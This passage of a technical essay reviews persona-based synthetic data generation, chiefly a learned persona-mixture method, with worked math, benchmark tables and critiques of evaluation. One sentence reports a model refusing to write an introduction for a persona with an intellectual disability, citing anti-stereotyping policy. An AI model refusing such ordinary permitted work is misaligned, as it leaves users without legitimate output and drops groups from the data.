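Persona Hub achieves variety through scale, with 1,015,863,523 personas. In *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) describe how they built it. They showed models a huge number of web pages and asked who was likely to read, write, like or dislike each one. A guideline on giving injections to children, for example, produced a paediatric nurse. To include people who leave few traces on the web, they then asked the models who was in a close relationship with each persona, and repeated this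 for six rounds. This added personas such as a child with a chronic illness, derived from the nurse, and a beggar, derived from a shelter worker.

Ge and colleagues then removed near-duplicates, first by comparing words and then by comparing embeddings, with a similarity threshold of 0.9 for both. This keeps the collection varied but discards information about how common each kind of person is. If a million pages suggest almost the same nurse and one suggests a beekeeper, the collection may keep one of each. A random sample from Persona Hub therefore doesn't represent any population, even though the collection contains about one persona for every eight people on Earth. Each persona is also only loosely tied to its original text, since a likely reader of the injection guideline might not write anything like it.

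### Starting from one person's ratings

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tied persona descriptions most closely to actual people. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a set of items that one rater had labelled and asked it to describe the values that might explain the ratings. They then trained a second model, Gemma 2 9B, to predict ratings from such profiles, and tested it on raters it had not seen, using items that Gemini had not used to write those raters' profiles.

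They measured how much a description $g$ of the rater improves predictions of the rating $Y$ for an item $X$:

$$I = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, g).$$

$H$ is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the rater's actual answer, so better predictions make $H$ smaller. In an invented example, the model gives each actual answer a probability of 0.50 with no information about the rater, 0.60 with the rater's earlier labels, and 0.57 with only the profile. The labels reduce $H$ by 0.263 bits and the profile reduces it by 0.189 bits, so the profile keeps 72% of the useful information in the labels.

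The real profiles kept more than 70% on all four of the study's large datasets, although the raters in one were abstract values, rights and duties rather than people. Profiles were more informative than demographic details in four of the five datasets that had both. The exception was a survey of political opinions, where party affiliation was highly predictive. The results from the other four fit the earlier finding that age, gender and similar details explain little of the disagreement over contested texts.

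Sorensen and colleagues also grouped raters, but did not use K-means. From 100 candidate profiles, they searched for a small set that gave the most accurate predictions when each rater was assigned to the best-fitting profile. On a toxicity dataset, two profiles kept 60% of the useful information. One described a high tolerance for offensive language and the other a sensitivity to potential harm. With four profiles, the groups had nearly the same demographic makeup.

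The remaining loss comes from turning ratings into a few phrases. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that several sets of values could explain the same ratings, in which case the model may guess. A rater who marks an insult about a politician as harmless might care about free speech, dislike the politician or not find the word rude. Each profile fits that rating but predicts different answers on other items.

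### What the model adds

All these methods require a model to fill gaps, and its additions are not neutral. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied how much of each persona a model wrote. The simplest personas had only an age, sex, race and state from US census data. In other versions, models added facts such as income, added opinions and leisure interests, or wrote a free description. The more the models wrote, the further simulated votes drifted from real results and towards the Democrats. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and simulated their votes, the Democratic candidate ended up winning every state in 2024. The personas also became more positive in tone and more likely to choose *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Every version started from the same census details, so the models' additions are the most likely cause of these shifts.

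Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, had models invent people from 826 sets of answers to a 24-question personality test. GPT-4o had simulated these answers in an earlier study. The researchers then changed the answers to maximize Psychoticism, a trait associated with hostility and disregard for convention. The table shows the percentage of personas with each attribute:

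| Invented attribute | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, maximized | GPT-3.5, original | GPT-3.5, maximized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 25.7 | 4.7 | 90.8 | 88.7 |
| Non-binary | 29.2 | 88.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| LGBTQ+ | 29.9 | 94.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| White | 99.0 | 90.4 | 88.6 | 90.4 |
| Politically progressive | 34.6 | 97.7 | 16.5 | 38.7 |

Given identical answers, one model generated personas that were a quarter female and the other generated personas that were nine-tenths female, so demographic details like gender mostly reflect the model. GPT-4o also associated Psychoticism with non-binary and LGBTQ+ people. This is a harmful stereotype, and someone who saw only the finished personas could not tell where it came from.

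Stereotypes also appear when the prompt supplies the demographics. *A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,512 personas from three models with self-descriptions by 126 people. Words such as "heritage", "resilience" and "abuela" (Spanish for grandmother) were typical of the models' minority personas, while people of every race wrote mostly about work, family and daily life. The personas were also more positive than the self-descriptions. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, Hispanic personas averaged 0.81, compared with 0.48 for Hispanic participants. In *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025), a small comparison of ten personas written by people and ten by AI, readers judged the AI personas clearer and more informative, but also more stereotypical and unrealistically positive.

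The models' personas were also less varied in meaning. Their diversity score was 1.62 when the prompt gave only a race and 1.71 when it gave a full profile, compared with 1.91 for people. The paper's formula, an average distance between embeddings, can't produce values this far above 1, so only the comparison between scores is useful. The race-only result is unsurprising because the researchers sent the same prompt many times, so the gap that remained with full profiles is better evidence of lost variety.

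In *When AI Writes Personas*, Sethi, Salminen and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. They found that 600 model-written descriptions had a rich vocabulary, which hardly depended on the persona's age, gender or country. But they measured variety within each description, so their result doesn't show whether the descriptions differed from one another.

More detail in a persona doesn't necessarily make the text generated from it more varied. In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) compared 100 personas from Persona Hub with versions cut to the first clause, so that a PR manager with insights into press releases for influencers became "a PR manager". They measured how much the responses could be compressed, since repetitive text compresses more. DeepSeek-V3's responses shrank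 by a factor of 2.36 with no persona, 2.30 with the short personas and 2.27 with the full ones. With Llama 3.3 70B, the short and full versions tied at 2.71. The "with a focus on" part of a reporter persona might therefore add little variety by this measure. However, the study paired personas with creative-writing tasks at random, so the details were often irrelevant, whereas a reporter's speciality bears directly on a news article.

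*Whose Personae?* (2025) reviewed 63 persona studies and found that only 35% explicitly discussed whether their personas were representative. Some groups may also be missing because models refuse to portray them. In *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), the model HER-32B sometimes refused to write an introduction for a persona with an intellectual disability, citing policies against stereotyping. One possible remedy is to choose the attributes without relying on the model. *DeepPersona* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) sampled them step by step from a large taxonomy. This made profiles 44% more distinctive than those from earlier methods and reduced the gap between simulated and real survey answers by 31.7%.

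None of these studies tested personas summarized from groups of real texts. Ten articles constrain a model more than a census entry does, and a reporter persona that mentions only a speciality leaves little room for racial stereotypes. Personas of restaurant and film reviewers leave more room for them, and a model's tendency to write agreeable people could make those reviewers' negative reviews milder. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that writing personas without personal data may introduce bias. Their system also puts a real text in the prompt beside each persona, so the output does not depend on the description alone.

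## How does a mixture of personas choose and combine roles?

Bui and colleagues built a system that draws one persona at random for each text it generates. A small network computes the probabilities for this draw, called mixing weights. The system then draws a real text, called an exemplar, to put beside the persona in the prompt. Training adjusts the small network and leaves the language model unchanged.

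### A weighted average

Let $g_1, \dots, g_K$ be the persona descriptions and $\pi_k$ the mixing weight of persona $k$. The probability that the mixture produces a text $y$ for an input $x$ is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \, p(y \mid g_k, x), \qquad \sum_{k} \pi_k = 1.$$

Each term is the chance of drawing a persona multiplied by the chance that the model then writes $y$ in that role.

Suppose there are only two personas, a baseball reporter with a weight of 0.731 and a business reporter with a weight of 0.269. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The text is the article about the ballpark bond. The model would write it with probability 0.02 as the baseball reporter and 0.10 as the business reporter, so the mixture gives it

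$$0.731 \times 0.02 + 0.269 \times 0.10 \approx 0.042.$$

The weights can change with the input. In an example from Bui and colleagues, critics may write more of the reviews of an art-house film, and casual viewers more of the reviews of an action film.

A mixture can also use equal weights instead of learned ones. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026), a method for training models without making their personas less distinct, draws each persona from its pool with equal probability. Equal weights would give the ballpark article a probability of 0.06, up from 0.042 with the example's weights, which favour the persona that does worse on this article. Learning the weights is only worthwhile if they perform better than equal weights over many texts.

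Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, argue that a base model is already a mixture of this kind. It learned from text by many people, so continuing a conversation means picking a plausible speaker and writing what that speaker would say. But the weight on each speaker is implicit, and a developer can't look it up or change it. Kang and colleagues also argue that instruction tuning replaces the many speakers with a single assistant voice. Bui and colleagues used an instruction-tuned model, Llama 3 8B, so on this view their explicit weights restored some of the variety that tuning removed.

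### The persona gate

The part of the network that computes the weights is called the persona gate. The sentence encoder first turns the input and each persona description into an embedding of 768 numbers. One learned matrix reduces the input's embedding to 128 numbers, and another does the same for the personas. The gate then multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, which gives persona $k$ a score $s_k$. A function called softmax converts the scores into weights:

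$$\pi_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{s_l}}.$$

The weights in the example come from scores of 2 and 1. Since $e^2 = 7.39$ and $e^1 = 2.72$, the baseball reporter gets $7.39/10.11 = 0.731$ and the business reporter gets 0.269. No weight is exactly zero, and only the difference between scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same weights.

It is unclear whether the gate can vary its weights on AG News. The prompts for restaurant reviews and for reviews from the film site IMDB name the restaurant or film, but the AG News prompt has no slot for an input, and Bui and colleagues don't explain what the gate receives instead. If it receives the same thing every time, its weights are a fixed list of 100 probabilities.

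### The exemplar gate and the temperatures

Bui and colleagues added exemplars because they expected personas alone to produce repetitive texts that don't closely match the target population. Kang and colleagues similarly point out that a few traits fit a huge number of people, so two runs with the same short description can fill in contradictory details. They found that short samples of a particular person's dialogue can keep a base model consistent with that speaker. An exemplar in the persona mixture is a looser guide, because its writer may have little in common with the persona it is paired with.

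A second gate chooses the exemplar after the persona has been drawn. For persona $k$, exemplar $j$ gets the weight

$$\Omega_{kj} = \frac{e^{(\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{g}_k) \cdot \mathbf{e}_j}}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} e^{(\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{g}_k) \cdot \mathbf{e}_m}},$$

where $\mathbf{x}$, $\mathbf{g}_k$ and $\mathbf{e}_j$ are the 128-number versions of the input, the persona and the exemplar, and $N$ is the number of exemplars. The gate adds the input to the persona before comparing them with the exemplar. A new film title therefore shifts the relative odds of two exemplars by the same factor for a critic as for a casual viewer, even if it ought to affect them differently.

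Suppose the pool holds three of the invented headlines, and the exemplar gate scores them 2, 1 and 0 for the baseball reporter and 0, 1.5 and 2 for the business reporter. Each cell shows the exemplar's weight for that persona, followed by the weight of the whole pair, $\pi_k \Omega_{kj}$:

| Persona | Late homer sends series to game seven | City approves bond for new ballpark | Retailer's profits beat forecasts |
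|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball reporter (0.731) | 0.665; pair 0.486 | 0.245; pair 0.179 | 0.090; pair 0.066 |
| Business reporter (0.269) | 0.078; pair 0.021 | 0.348; pair 0.094 | 0.574; pair 0.154 |

Each persona also has its own temperature, $\tau_k$. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token, divides the logits by the temperature and applies softmax. In Google's example of the jumping dog, "fence" was 6.4 times as probable as "ledge". If that was the ratio at a temperature of 1, it would be about 22 at 0.6, the temperature at which Bui and colleagues start every persona. Training can then raise the temperature of a persona whose texts vary a lot and lower that of one whose texts are formulaic.

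Most of the temperatures probably rise. Kang and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models give their own output a much higher probability than text by people, and raising the temperature is the usual correction for that kind of overconfidence. Bui and colleagues don't report the final temperatures.

Putting the two gates and the temperatures together gives the complete formula:

$$p_{\text{mix}}(y \mid x) = \sum_{(k,\,j)} w_{kj} \; p_{\tau_k}(y \mid x, g_k, x_j, y_j), \qquad w_{kj} = \pi_k \Omega_{kj}.$$

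The sum runs over every pair of a persona $k$ and an exemplar $j$, and $w_{kj}$ is the pair's weight. The term $p_{\tau_k}$ is the language model's probability at persona $k$'s temperature, and $(x_j, y_j)$ is exemplar $j$ with its own input, such as a film title and its review. The two-level design comes from *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm* (Jordan and Jacobs, 1994), which combined simple statistical models and tested them on simulated robot movements. Bui and colleagues instead use a single language model with different prompts.

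### How the gates learn

Bui and colleagues train the gates without labels showing which persona wrote which text. They use maximum likelihood, adjusting the matrices and temperatures to give the real texts as high a probability as possible under the mixture. That is, they maximize the sum of $\log p_{\text{mix}}(y_i \mid x_i)$ over all the training texts. If there are three matrices, each 768 by 128, they hold about 295,000 numbers, compared with 8 billion in the language model.

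The two-persona example shows how this works. Of the 0.042 that the mixture gives the ballpark article, the business reporter contributes 0.0269, or 65%, although its weight is only 27%. Write $r_k$ for a persona's share of the probability. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the persona's score is

$$\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial s_k} = r_k - \pi_k.$$

For the business reporter this slope is $0.648 - 0.269 = 0.379$, and for the baseball reporter it is −0.379. Training therefore raises the business reporter's score and lowers the baseball reporter's. Moving each score by the full slope would raise the business reporter's from 1 to 1.38 and lower the baseball reporter's from 2 to 1.62. Their weights would become 0.44 and 0.56, and the probability of the article would rise from 0.042 to 0.055. In practice, training changes the scores indirectly, by adjusting the matrices,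 and training on the next article may reverse the change.

Real articles have probabilities far smaller than 0.02, and small differences between prompts compound with each token. If one persona makes each token 5% more probable than another does, it makes a 40-token article 7 times as probable and a 200-token review about 17,000 times as probable. For long texts, a single persona and exemplar will usually contribute nearly all of the probability.

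The final weights are the ones that help this particular language model predict the articles, so they don't measure the makeup of the population. For example, a weight of 0.2 for baseball reporters doesn't mean that they write a fifth of the news. If the model imitates business reporters badly, training may give some of their weight to another persona. And if two personas have the same effect on the model's output, any split of weight between them fits the data equally well.

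### Why only four pairs per text

Training with the complete formula would take a great deal of computation, because the language model would have to process each text with every combination of persona and exemplar. With 100 personas and 1,000 exemplars, each text would need 100,000 passes. The AG News training set has 96,000 articles, so going through it once would take 9.6 billion passes.

Bui and colleagues avoid this by first computing the weights of all the pairs, which uses only the gates and takes little compute. They then run the language model on only the four pairs with the highest weights, which cuts the 9.6 billion passes to 384,000. In the table above, the top four pairs have a combined weight of 0.91, so leaving out the rest loses little. But if the weights were spread evenly over 100,000 pairs, the top four would have only 0.004% of the total. The shortcut gives a good estimate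 only when the weight is concentrated on a few pairs, or when the pairs it leaves out give the text very little probability.

The idea comes from Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*. They built models out of up to thousands of small networks, called experts, and used a gate to select a handful to run for each input. They found that such gates tend to select the same few experts, which then get more training and are selected even more often. To prevent this, they added random noise to the gate's scores before choosing the top few experts, and a penalty for using the experts unequally.

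Personas can't improve with use in this way, because the language model is frozen, but a related problem remains. Training on a text doesn't directly raise the weight of a pair outside the top four, however well that pair would have predicted the text. Its weight can still rise, but only as a side effect of changes to other pairs, since all the pairs share the same matrices. The problem would be worst on AG News if the gates do receive the same input every time, because the same four pairs would be selected for every article until an update changed the ranking. Bui and colleagues mention neither noise nor a penalty. When the system generates texts, it draws from all the personas and exemplars, including pairs never selected during training.

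The exemplars come from the training data, so the target text the gates are learning from may also be in the pool. If the target is the ballpark article, for example, a prompt that contains the article and asks for something similar makes an exact copy much more probable. The gates would learn to pair each text with itself, which is useless for generating new ones. Bui and colleagues therefore mask the target text at random during training so that it can't serve as its own exemplar. This doesn't remove near copies, such as two newspapers' versions of the same agency report.

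### Writing one news item

With the weights from the table, the system would write one news item as follows:

1. It draws a persona. A random number between 0 and 1 comes out as 0.40, which is below 0.731, so the persona is the baseball reporter.
2. It draws an exemplar, using the baseball reporter's row. A second random number, 0.80, falls between 0.665 and 0.910, which selects the ballpark bond.
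3. It builds the prompt. The system message tells the model to embody the persona in the description. The user message gives the description, presents the ballpark article as a news blurb that the model has written, and asks for a short blurb similar to it.
4. The language model writes the blurb at the baseball reporter's temperature.

(The AG News prompt that Bui and colleagues print has a blank where the persona description should be, probably because a placeholder went missing in typesetting.)

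The new article gets its topic label from the persona, so this one is labelled sports, even though the prompt asks for something similar to an exemplar about public finance. The mismatch would be greater if the draw had paired the baseball reporter with the retailer's profits, which happens 6.6% of the time in the example. The model might then write an ordinary business story that enters the training data labelled sports. Such errors should be rare if the exemplar gate has learned to match topics, but training rewards the gate only for predicting texts, not for correct labels.

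The system writes each response using one persona and one exemplar, without computing the weighted average. Drawing a persona with probability $\pi_k$ and then writing in that role produces $y$ with exactly the probability in the weighted sum, so the results follow the formula over thousands of items.

Averaging the personas' next-token probabilities at every step would give different results. Suppose the baseball reporter always writes "home run" and the business reporter always writes "rate cut", but the business reporter would follow "home" with "loans". A mixture with equal weights produces each reporter's phrase half the time. Averaging word by word would sometimes produce "home loans", which neither reporter would write alone.

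When the output is a single choice from a short list, a program can compute the average directly. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) does this for survey questions. To simulate answers from Moldova, it samples Moldovan respondents from the World Values Survey and turns their answers into personas. It then averages the probabilities the model gives to each answer under the different personas. A system that writes news articles has to sample instead of computing the average, because nobody could list every possible article.

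### Merging personas into a new one

Bui and colleagues also tried merging two, four or eight personas for the same article, and merging two worked best. They drew pairs of personas and exemplars according to the mixing weights, and asked the language model to write one new persona description from them. Their request presented all the descriptions and articles as one reporter's, and included the same sample baseball persona as the prompt used to write the original descriptions. They then put the new description into the usual kind of prompt, along with all the exemplars they had drawn.

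"Mixing personas" could mean drawing one persona at a time or merging them into one, but merging doesn't compute the weighted average in the formula. If the system draws one persona at a time, a baseball reporter writes some articles and a business reporter writes others. A merged persona might be a reporter who covers the business side of baseball and writes about stadium bonds and television rights in almost every article.

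In probabilities, the difference is between

$$\pi_1 \, p(y \mid g_1, x) + \pi_2 \, p(y \mid g_2, x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p(y \mid g_{\text{merged}}, x).$$

The first expression always lies between the two personas' own probabilities, so for the ballpark article it stays between 0.02 and 0.10 whatever the weights are. The second expression can fall outside the two personas' range. For example, the merged reporter might write the ballpark article with probability 0.30, and a plain match report with a lower probability than either original persona.

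When personas are merged, the weights only affect which ones go into the request. The request doesn't mention the weights, so a persona with a weight of 0.7 has no more influence on the new description than one with a weight of 0.01. The request also asks for a short description, so a merger of eight reporters has to leave out most of their specialities or replace them with something vaguer.

Merging personas changes both the description and the number of exemplars. A prompt with a merged persona and two exemplars might produce better articles only because of the second exemplar. Comparing it with a prompt that has one original persona and two exemplars would separate the two effects. Merged personas would also need new topic labels if their articles were used as training data.

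### What access each stage requires

| Stage | What it needs from the language model |
|---|---|
| Writing or merging personas | Generated text |
| Training the gates | The probability of a given text under a given prompt |
| Training the temperatures | The logits of all possible tokens at each position |
| Generating texts | Generated text and control over the temperature |

Training the gates requires only the total probability of each text, but training the temperatures requires all the logits, because changing a temperature changes the probability of every token. Neither requires changing the language model or computing gradients inside it.

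Bui and colleagues acknowledge that this makes training difficult with closed models such as ChatGPT. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities, though GPT-5.1 still returned some. Even the probabilities of a model's own output would not be enough, because training needs the probability the model assigns to articles that people wrote.

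A developer can get around this by training the gates on an open model and generating texts with another. The gates depend only on the sentence encoder's embeddings, so they produce the same weights whichever model generates the texts. Bui and colleagues trained on Llama 3 8B and generated articles with Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. The weights may suit the new model less well, because the gates were trained to help Llama predict the texts.

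Some newer models also restrict the generation stage. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that requests to Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, can fail if they set a temperature, so a developer might have to give up the learned temperatures. Requests can also fail if they supply the opening words of the model's answer, as the prompts for writing and merging personas do. This second problem is easier to fix because the developer can ask for the same format in the instructions.

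## Does persona mixing produce better training data and better classifiers?

Bui and colleagues found that text from the persona mixture resembled real articles and reviews much more closely than text from four rival methods. Classifiers trained on it were also clearly better on two of the four datasets tested. But the resemblance depends heavily on the real examples in the prompts, and the experiments don't show how much the personas add to a classifier's accuracy.

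This system uses personas only to write the training text. Llama 3 8B writes 5,000 texts in the mixture's roles, each text gets a label, and DistilBERT, a much smaller model, learns to classify from them. DistilBERT's input contains no persona, so the baseball reporter persona can affect how it labels a real story about a ballpark bond only through the articles Llama wrote in that role.

On AG News, each article takes its topic label from its persona. The prompt states the sentiment for the other three datasets, which are Yelp restaurant reviews, IMDB film reviews, and SST-2, which contains sentences from film reviews. For example, a prompt might state that the reviewer watched the film and had a positive impression. The 5,000 reviews are split evenly between positive and negative.

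### The classifiers' scores

The four rivals generated their text with the same Llama model:

- ZeroGen names the class, such as "sports", and asks for a text.
- AttrPrompt does the same but adds random details, such as a writing style or a location, from lists that ChatGPT wrote.
- ProGen works in rounds. It estimates which of its generated texts would help a classifier most and puts those in later prompts as examples.
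- PICLe picks examples from a pool by comparing how probable each one is under the original model and under a version fine-tuned on the target persona.

Bui and colleagues tested every classifier on human-written texts with human labels. These are the F1 scores for each source of training text:

| Dataset | Human-written | Persona mixture | AttrPrompt | PICLe | ProGen | ZeroGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
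| AG News | 0.903 | 0.871 | 0.836 | 0.759 | 0.722 | 0.624 |
| Yelp | 0.896 | 0.867 | 0.864 | 0.738 | 0.843 | 0.860 |
| SST-2 | 0.919 | 0.845 | 0.838 | 0.833 | 0.785 | 0.766 |
| IMDB | 0.877 | 0.865 | 0.793 | 0.815 | 0.810 | 0.821 |

The persona mixture beat the best rival on every dataset, by 3.5, 0.3, 0.7 and 4.4 points. The paper describes this as an improvement of "up to" 2.68% over AttrPrompt, but 2.68% is the average of the four relative gains in its table (4.19%, 0.35%, 0.84% and 5.36%). The largest gain is twice that average and is measured against ZeroGen, the best rival on IMDB. The two smallest gains are close to zero.

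On SST-2, the gain is about 13 of the 1,821 test sentences. By McNemar's test, that would be significant only if there were no more than 43 sentences that one classifier got right and the other got wrong. Each classifier got nearly 300 wrong, so they would have to share over 90% of their errors, which is unlikely for classifiers trained on different texts. The gains on AG News and IMDB are roughly 270 articles and 620 reviews, too large to be explained by the choice of test items. Repeating the generation and training would also change the scores, and the paper reports only one score for each method.

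Bui and colleagues suggest that Llama already writes Yelp reviews much like real ones, which leaves little room for improvement. ZeroGen's 0.860 on Yelp fits that explanation, but it doesn't explain the small gain on SST-2, where the best competing method was 8.1 points below human-written data and persona mixing closed only 0.7 points of that gap.

AttrPrompt is a useful comparison because it varies the prompts with random details but uses no personas or real articles. On AG News it scored 21.2 points above ZeroGen, while the persona mixture scored 24.7 points above ZeroGen. AttrPrompt's gain was therefore about 86% of the persona mixture's.

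The persona mixture also used more real data than most of its rivals. Its gates were trained on the AG News training set, and its prompts contained articles from a pool of 1,000 real ones. ZeroGen and AttrPrompt used no real articles, and ProGen used its own output as examples. Someone with thousands of unlabelled articles could have Llama label them, then train DistilBERT on the results. The text would be real, and only the labels could be wrong. Bui and colleagues don't report this comparison. The case for persona mixing would be stronger where real texts are scarce, or where a developer can't train on them directly.

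### How closely the text resembles real text

Bui and colleagues used three measures to compare the generated texts with the human-written test set. All three work on embeddings.

FID, or Fréchet Inception Distance, comes from research on generated images. It compares the average position of the two sets of embeddings and the way they spread around it:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

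Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the averages for real and generated texts, and $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ are their covariances, which describe the spread. If an embedding were a single number, FID would be the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose real and generated articles both average 5, but the standard deviation is 3 for real articles and 1 for generated ones. The FID is 4 because the generated articles are too alike. Lower is better, and 0 means that both the averages and the spreads match.

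MAUVE sorts real and generated texts together into 500 groups of similar texts and compares how the two sets are distributed over the groups. The score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. It falls if the model writes many texts of a kind that people rarely write, or misses a kind that people often write.

KL Cosine compares how similar the texts within each set are to one another. It takes the similarity of every pair of generated texts, makes a histogram, and measures how far this is from the same histogram for real texts:

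$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \log \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)},$$

where $P(i)$ is the share of generated pairs in bar $i$ and $Q(i)$ is the share of real pairs. With only two bars, if 30% of generated pairs and 10% of real pairs are "similar", the result is 0.15. Lower is better, and text that is more varied than real text also gets a worse score. The measure ignores subject matter, so a collection of cake recipes could score well against news articles if the recipes varied by the right amount.

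Averaged over the four datasets, the persona mixture improved on the best rival's FID by 58.8% and on the best rival's MAUVE by 27.9%. The gains in F1 were far smaller. FID and MAUVE measure how closely generated text resembles real text, which is a poor guide to how useful it is for training. On IMDB, AttrPrompt had the best FID of the four rivals (2.505) but produced the worst classifier, while ZeroGen had the worst FID (3.529) and produced the best. On Yelp, PICLe had the best FID and MAUVE among the rivals, yet its classifier scored 10.5 points below the next worst. Training a classifier requires correct labels as well as realistic text, and FID and MAUVE don't measure whether labels are correct.

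They also wouldn't detect copying. A program that repeated the 1,000 real articles word for word would do very well on all three, because those articles are a random sample of real news. The AG News prompt calls for a blurb "similar to the above blurb", so some generated articles may stay very close to their exemplars. Comparing each generated article with its exemplar would show how often this happens, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

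### What happens without exemplars or with different personas

To find out which parts of the system matter, Bui and colleagues removed or replaced them one by one on AG News. Researchers call these experiments ablations. The table includes two rivals for comparison:

| Version | FID (lower is better) | MAUVE (higher is better) | KL Cosine (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGen | 3.535 | 0.587 | 0.241 |
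| ProGen | 1.980 | 0.767 | 0.103 |
| Full persona mixture | 0.951 | 0.871 | 0.069 |
| No exemplars | 3.694 | 0.552 | 0.560 |
| General personas from GPT-4 | 1.674 | 0.807 | 0.174 |
| Random persona with its closest exemplar | 1.814 | 0.622 | 0.061 |
| Two personas merged | 0.776 | 0.925 | 0.039 |
| Four personas merged | 0.988 | 0.898 | 0.059 |
| Eight personas merged | 1.152 | 0.870 | 0.062 |
| Gemma 2 9B as the writer | 0.492 | 0.957 | 0.006 |
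| Mistral 7B as the writer | 0.923 | 0.869 | 0.081 |

Without exemplars, the system did slightly worse than ZeroGen on all three measures. Even with a hundred personas and a trained gate, its text was no closer to real news than the text ZeroGen produced by simply requesting an article on a given topic.

The personas made a smaller difference than the exemplars. Replacing the personas with 100 that GPT-4 wrote without any information about the dataset raised FID by 0.72, while removing the exemplars raised it by 2.74. Personas summarized from real articles therefore seem to help, but only when the prompt also includes a real article.

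The experiment has no version with exemplars but without personas, so we can't tell whether the personas improve on exemplars alone. The exemplars are a random sample of real news, so drawing one at random and asking for something similar should already spread the output across roughly the right subjects.

The version with random personas doesn't isolate the effect of the learned weights either. It drew the personas at random but always paired each with its closest exemplar, so the 100 personas used at most 100 of the 1,000 exemplars. That loss of variety in the prompts could explain the low MAUVE score. Drawing both at random would better test whether training the gates is worth the effort.

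Merging two personas improved all three scores. Merging eight worsened FID but left MAUVE almost unchanged and slightly improved KL Cosine, so the harm from larger mergers is less clear than the benefit of merging two. Part of that benefit may come from having two exemplars in the prompt. Bui and colleagues scored merged personas only on text similarity and did not train a classifier on the articles generated with them. An article generated by merging a sports reporter and a business reporter may also have no clear topic to use as a label, so better text could still produce a worse classifier.

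Two rewordings of the sentence that introduces the exemplar made little difference, moving FID from 0.951 to 0.955. More personas and more exemplars generally helped, up to about 2,000 exemplars. Changing the language model had a larger effect than merging. FID fell by almost half when Gemma 2 9B generated the text with the same gates. The paper doesn't show whether the rival methods would have gained as much from Gemma.

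### When the persona and the exemplar disagree

An AG News article takes its label from its persona, so the label can be wrong when the exemplar covers a different topic, as in the earlier pairing of a baseball reporter with a retailer's profits. This is a serious concern because the ablations show that the exemplar strongly influences the output. If the persona and exemplar have different topics in 10% of pairs, and the article follows the exemplar's topic each time, 500 of the 5,000 labels are wrong.

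How much harm 500 wrong labels do depends on where they fall. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of each topic's articles have wrong labels, split evenly among the other three topics. The correct label is still the most common one for every kind of article as long as

$$1 - \varepsilon > \frac{\varepsilon}{3},$$

which holds for any $\varepsilon$ below 75%. With enough data, a classifier could learn the right topics despite the noise, though 5,000 articles may not be enough to avoid some loss. Errors that follow a pattern are worse. If most of the 500 were stories about takeovers of software companies that the model wrote in technology roles, DistilBERT would learn to call such stories technology, and more articles of the same kind would only reinforce the mistake.

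Bui and colleagues don't report how often labels and articles agree. The F1 of 0.871 on human-labelled articles makes widespread systematic errors unlikely, but it doesn't rule out many random ones. Reading 200 generated articles and labelling them without seeing their personas would give a direct estimate. If 10% disagreed, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. A developer could avoid the problem by having a model label each finished article, which would take 5,000 short requests instead of 100.

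The reviews may contain a similar conflict. Bui and colleagues use the real labels only for testing, so a request for a positive review may come with a negative exemplar. If half of the exemplars are negative and they are drawn without regard to sentiment, about half of the 5,000 prompts pair a request for one sentiment with an exemplar of the other. Llama probably follows the requested sentiment in most cases, since the IMDB classifier came within 1.2 points of the one trained on human-written reviews. But Llama might write a lukewarm review when asked for a positive one and shown a scathing exemplar.

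The later *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) does check whether its personas change what a text is about. It rewrote the user's side of existing chatbot conversations in the style of 743,010 synthetic personas, while trying to keep each request the same. A model judged that 96.6% of the rewritten conversations preserved the user's intent. Under a stricter check, which also counted added or missing content and changes of scope, only about three in four messages kept exactly the same request, although nearly all kept its core.

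Keeping the core of a text would usually be enough to preserve its topic label. Sentiment labels change more easily, because one added complaint can turn a positive review into a mixed one. Models trained on Doan and colleagues' conversations performed about as well on capability benchmarks as models trained on the originals. This suggests the rewriting did little damage, but it doesn't show that personas make a model more capable.

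### Do persona mixtures make text more varied?

Synthetic training data is often repetitive, and mixing personas is meant to fix this. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, tested a simple mixture on three creative tasks: writing stories, writing slogans for a smartphone, and listing unusual uses for everyday objects. They combined five two-option personality traits into 32 profiles, which they weighted equally instead of learning the weights. They compared this mixture with a single neutral prompt at the same temperature.

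They first measured the average similarity between pairs of texts, on a scale from 0 to 1. If this is $\kappa^A$ for the model and $\kappa^H$ for people doing the same task, the model's diversity relative to people is

$$\rho = \frac{1 - \kappa^A}{1 - \kappa^H}.$$

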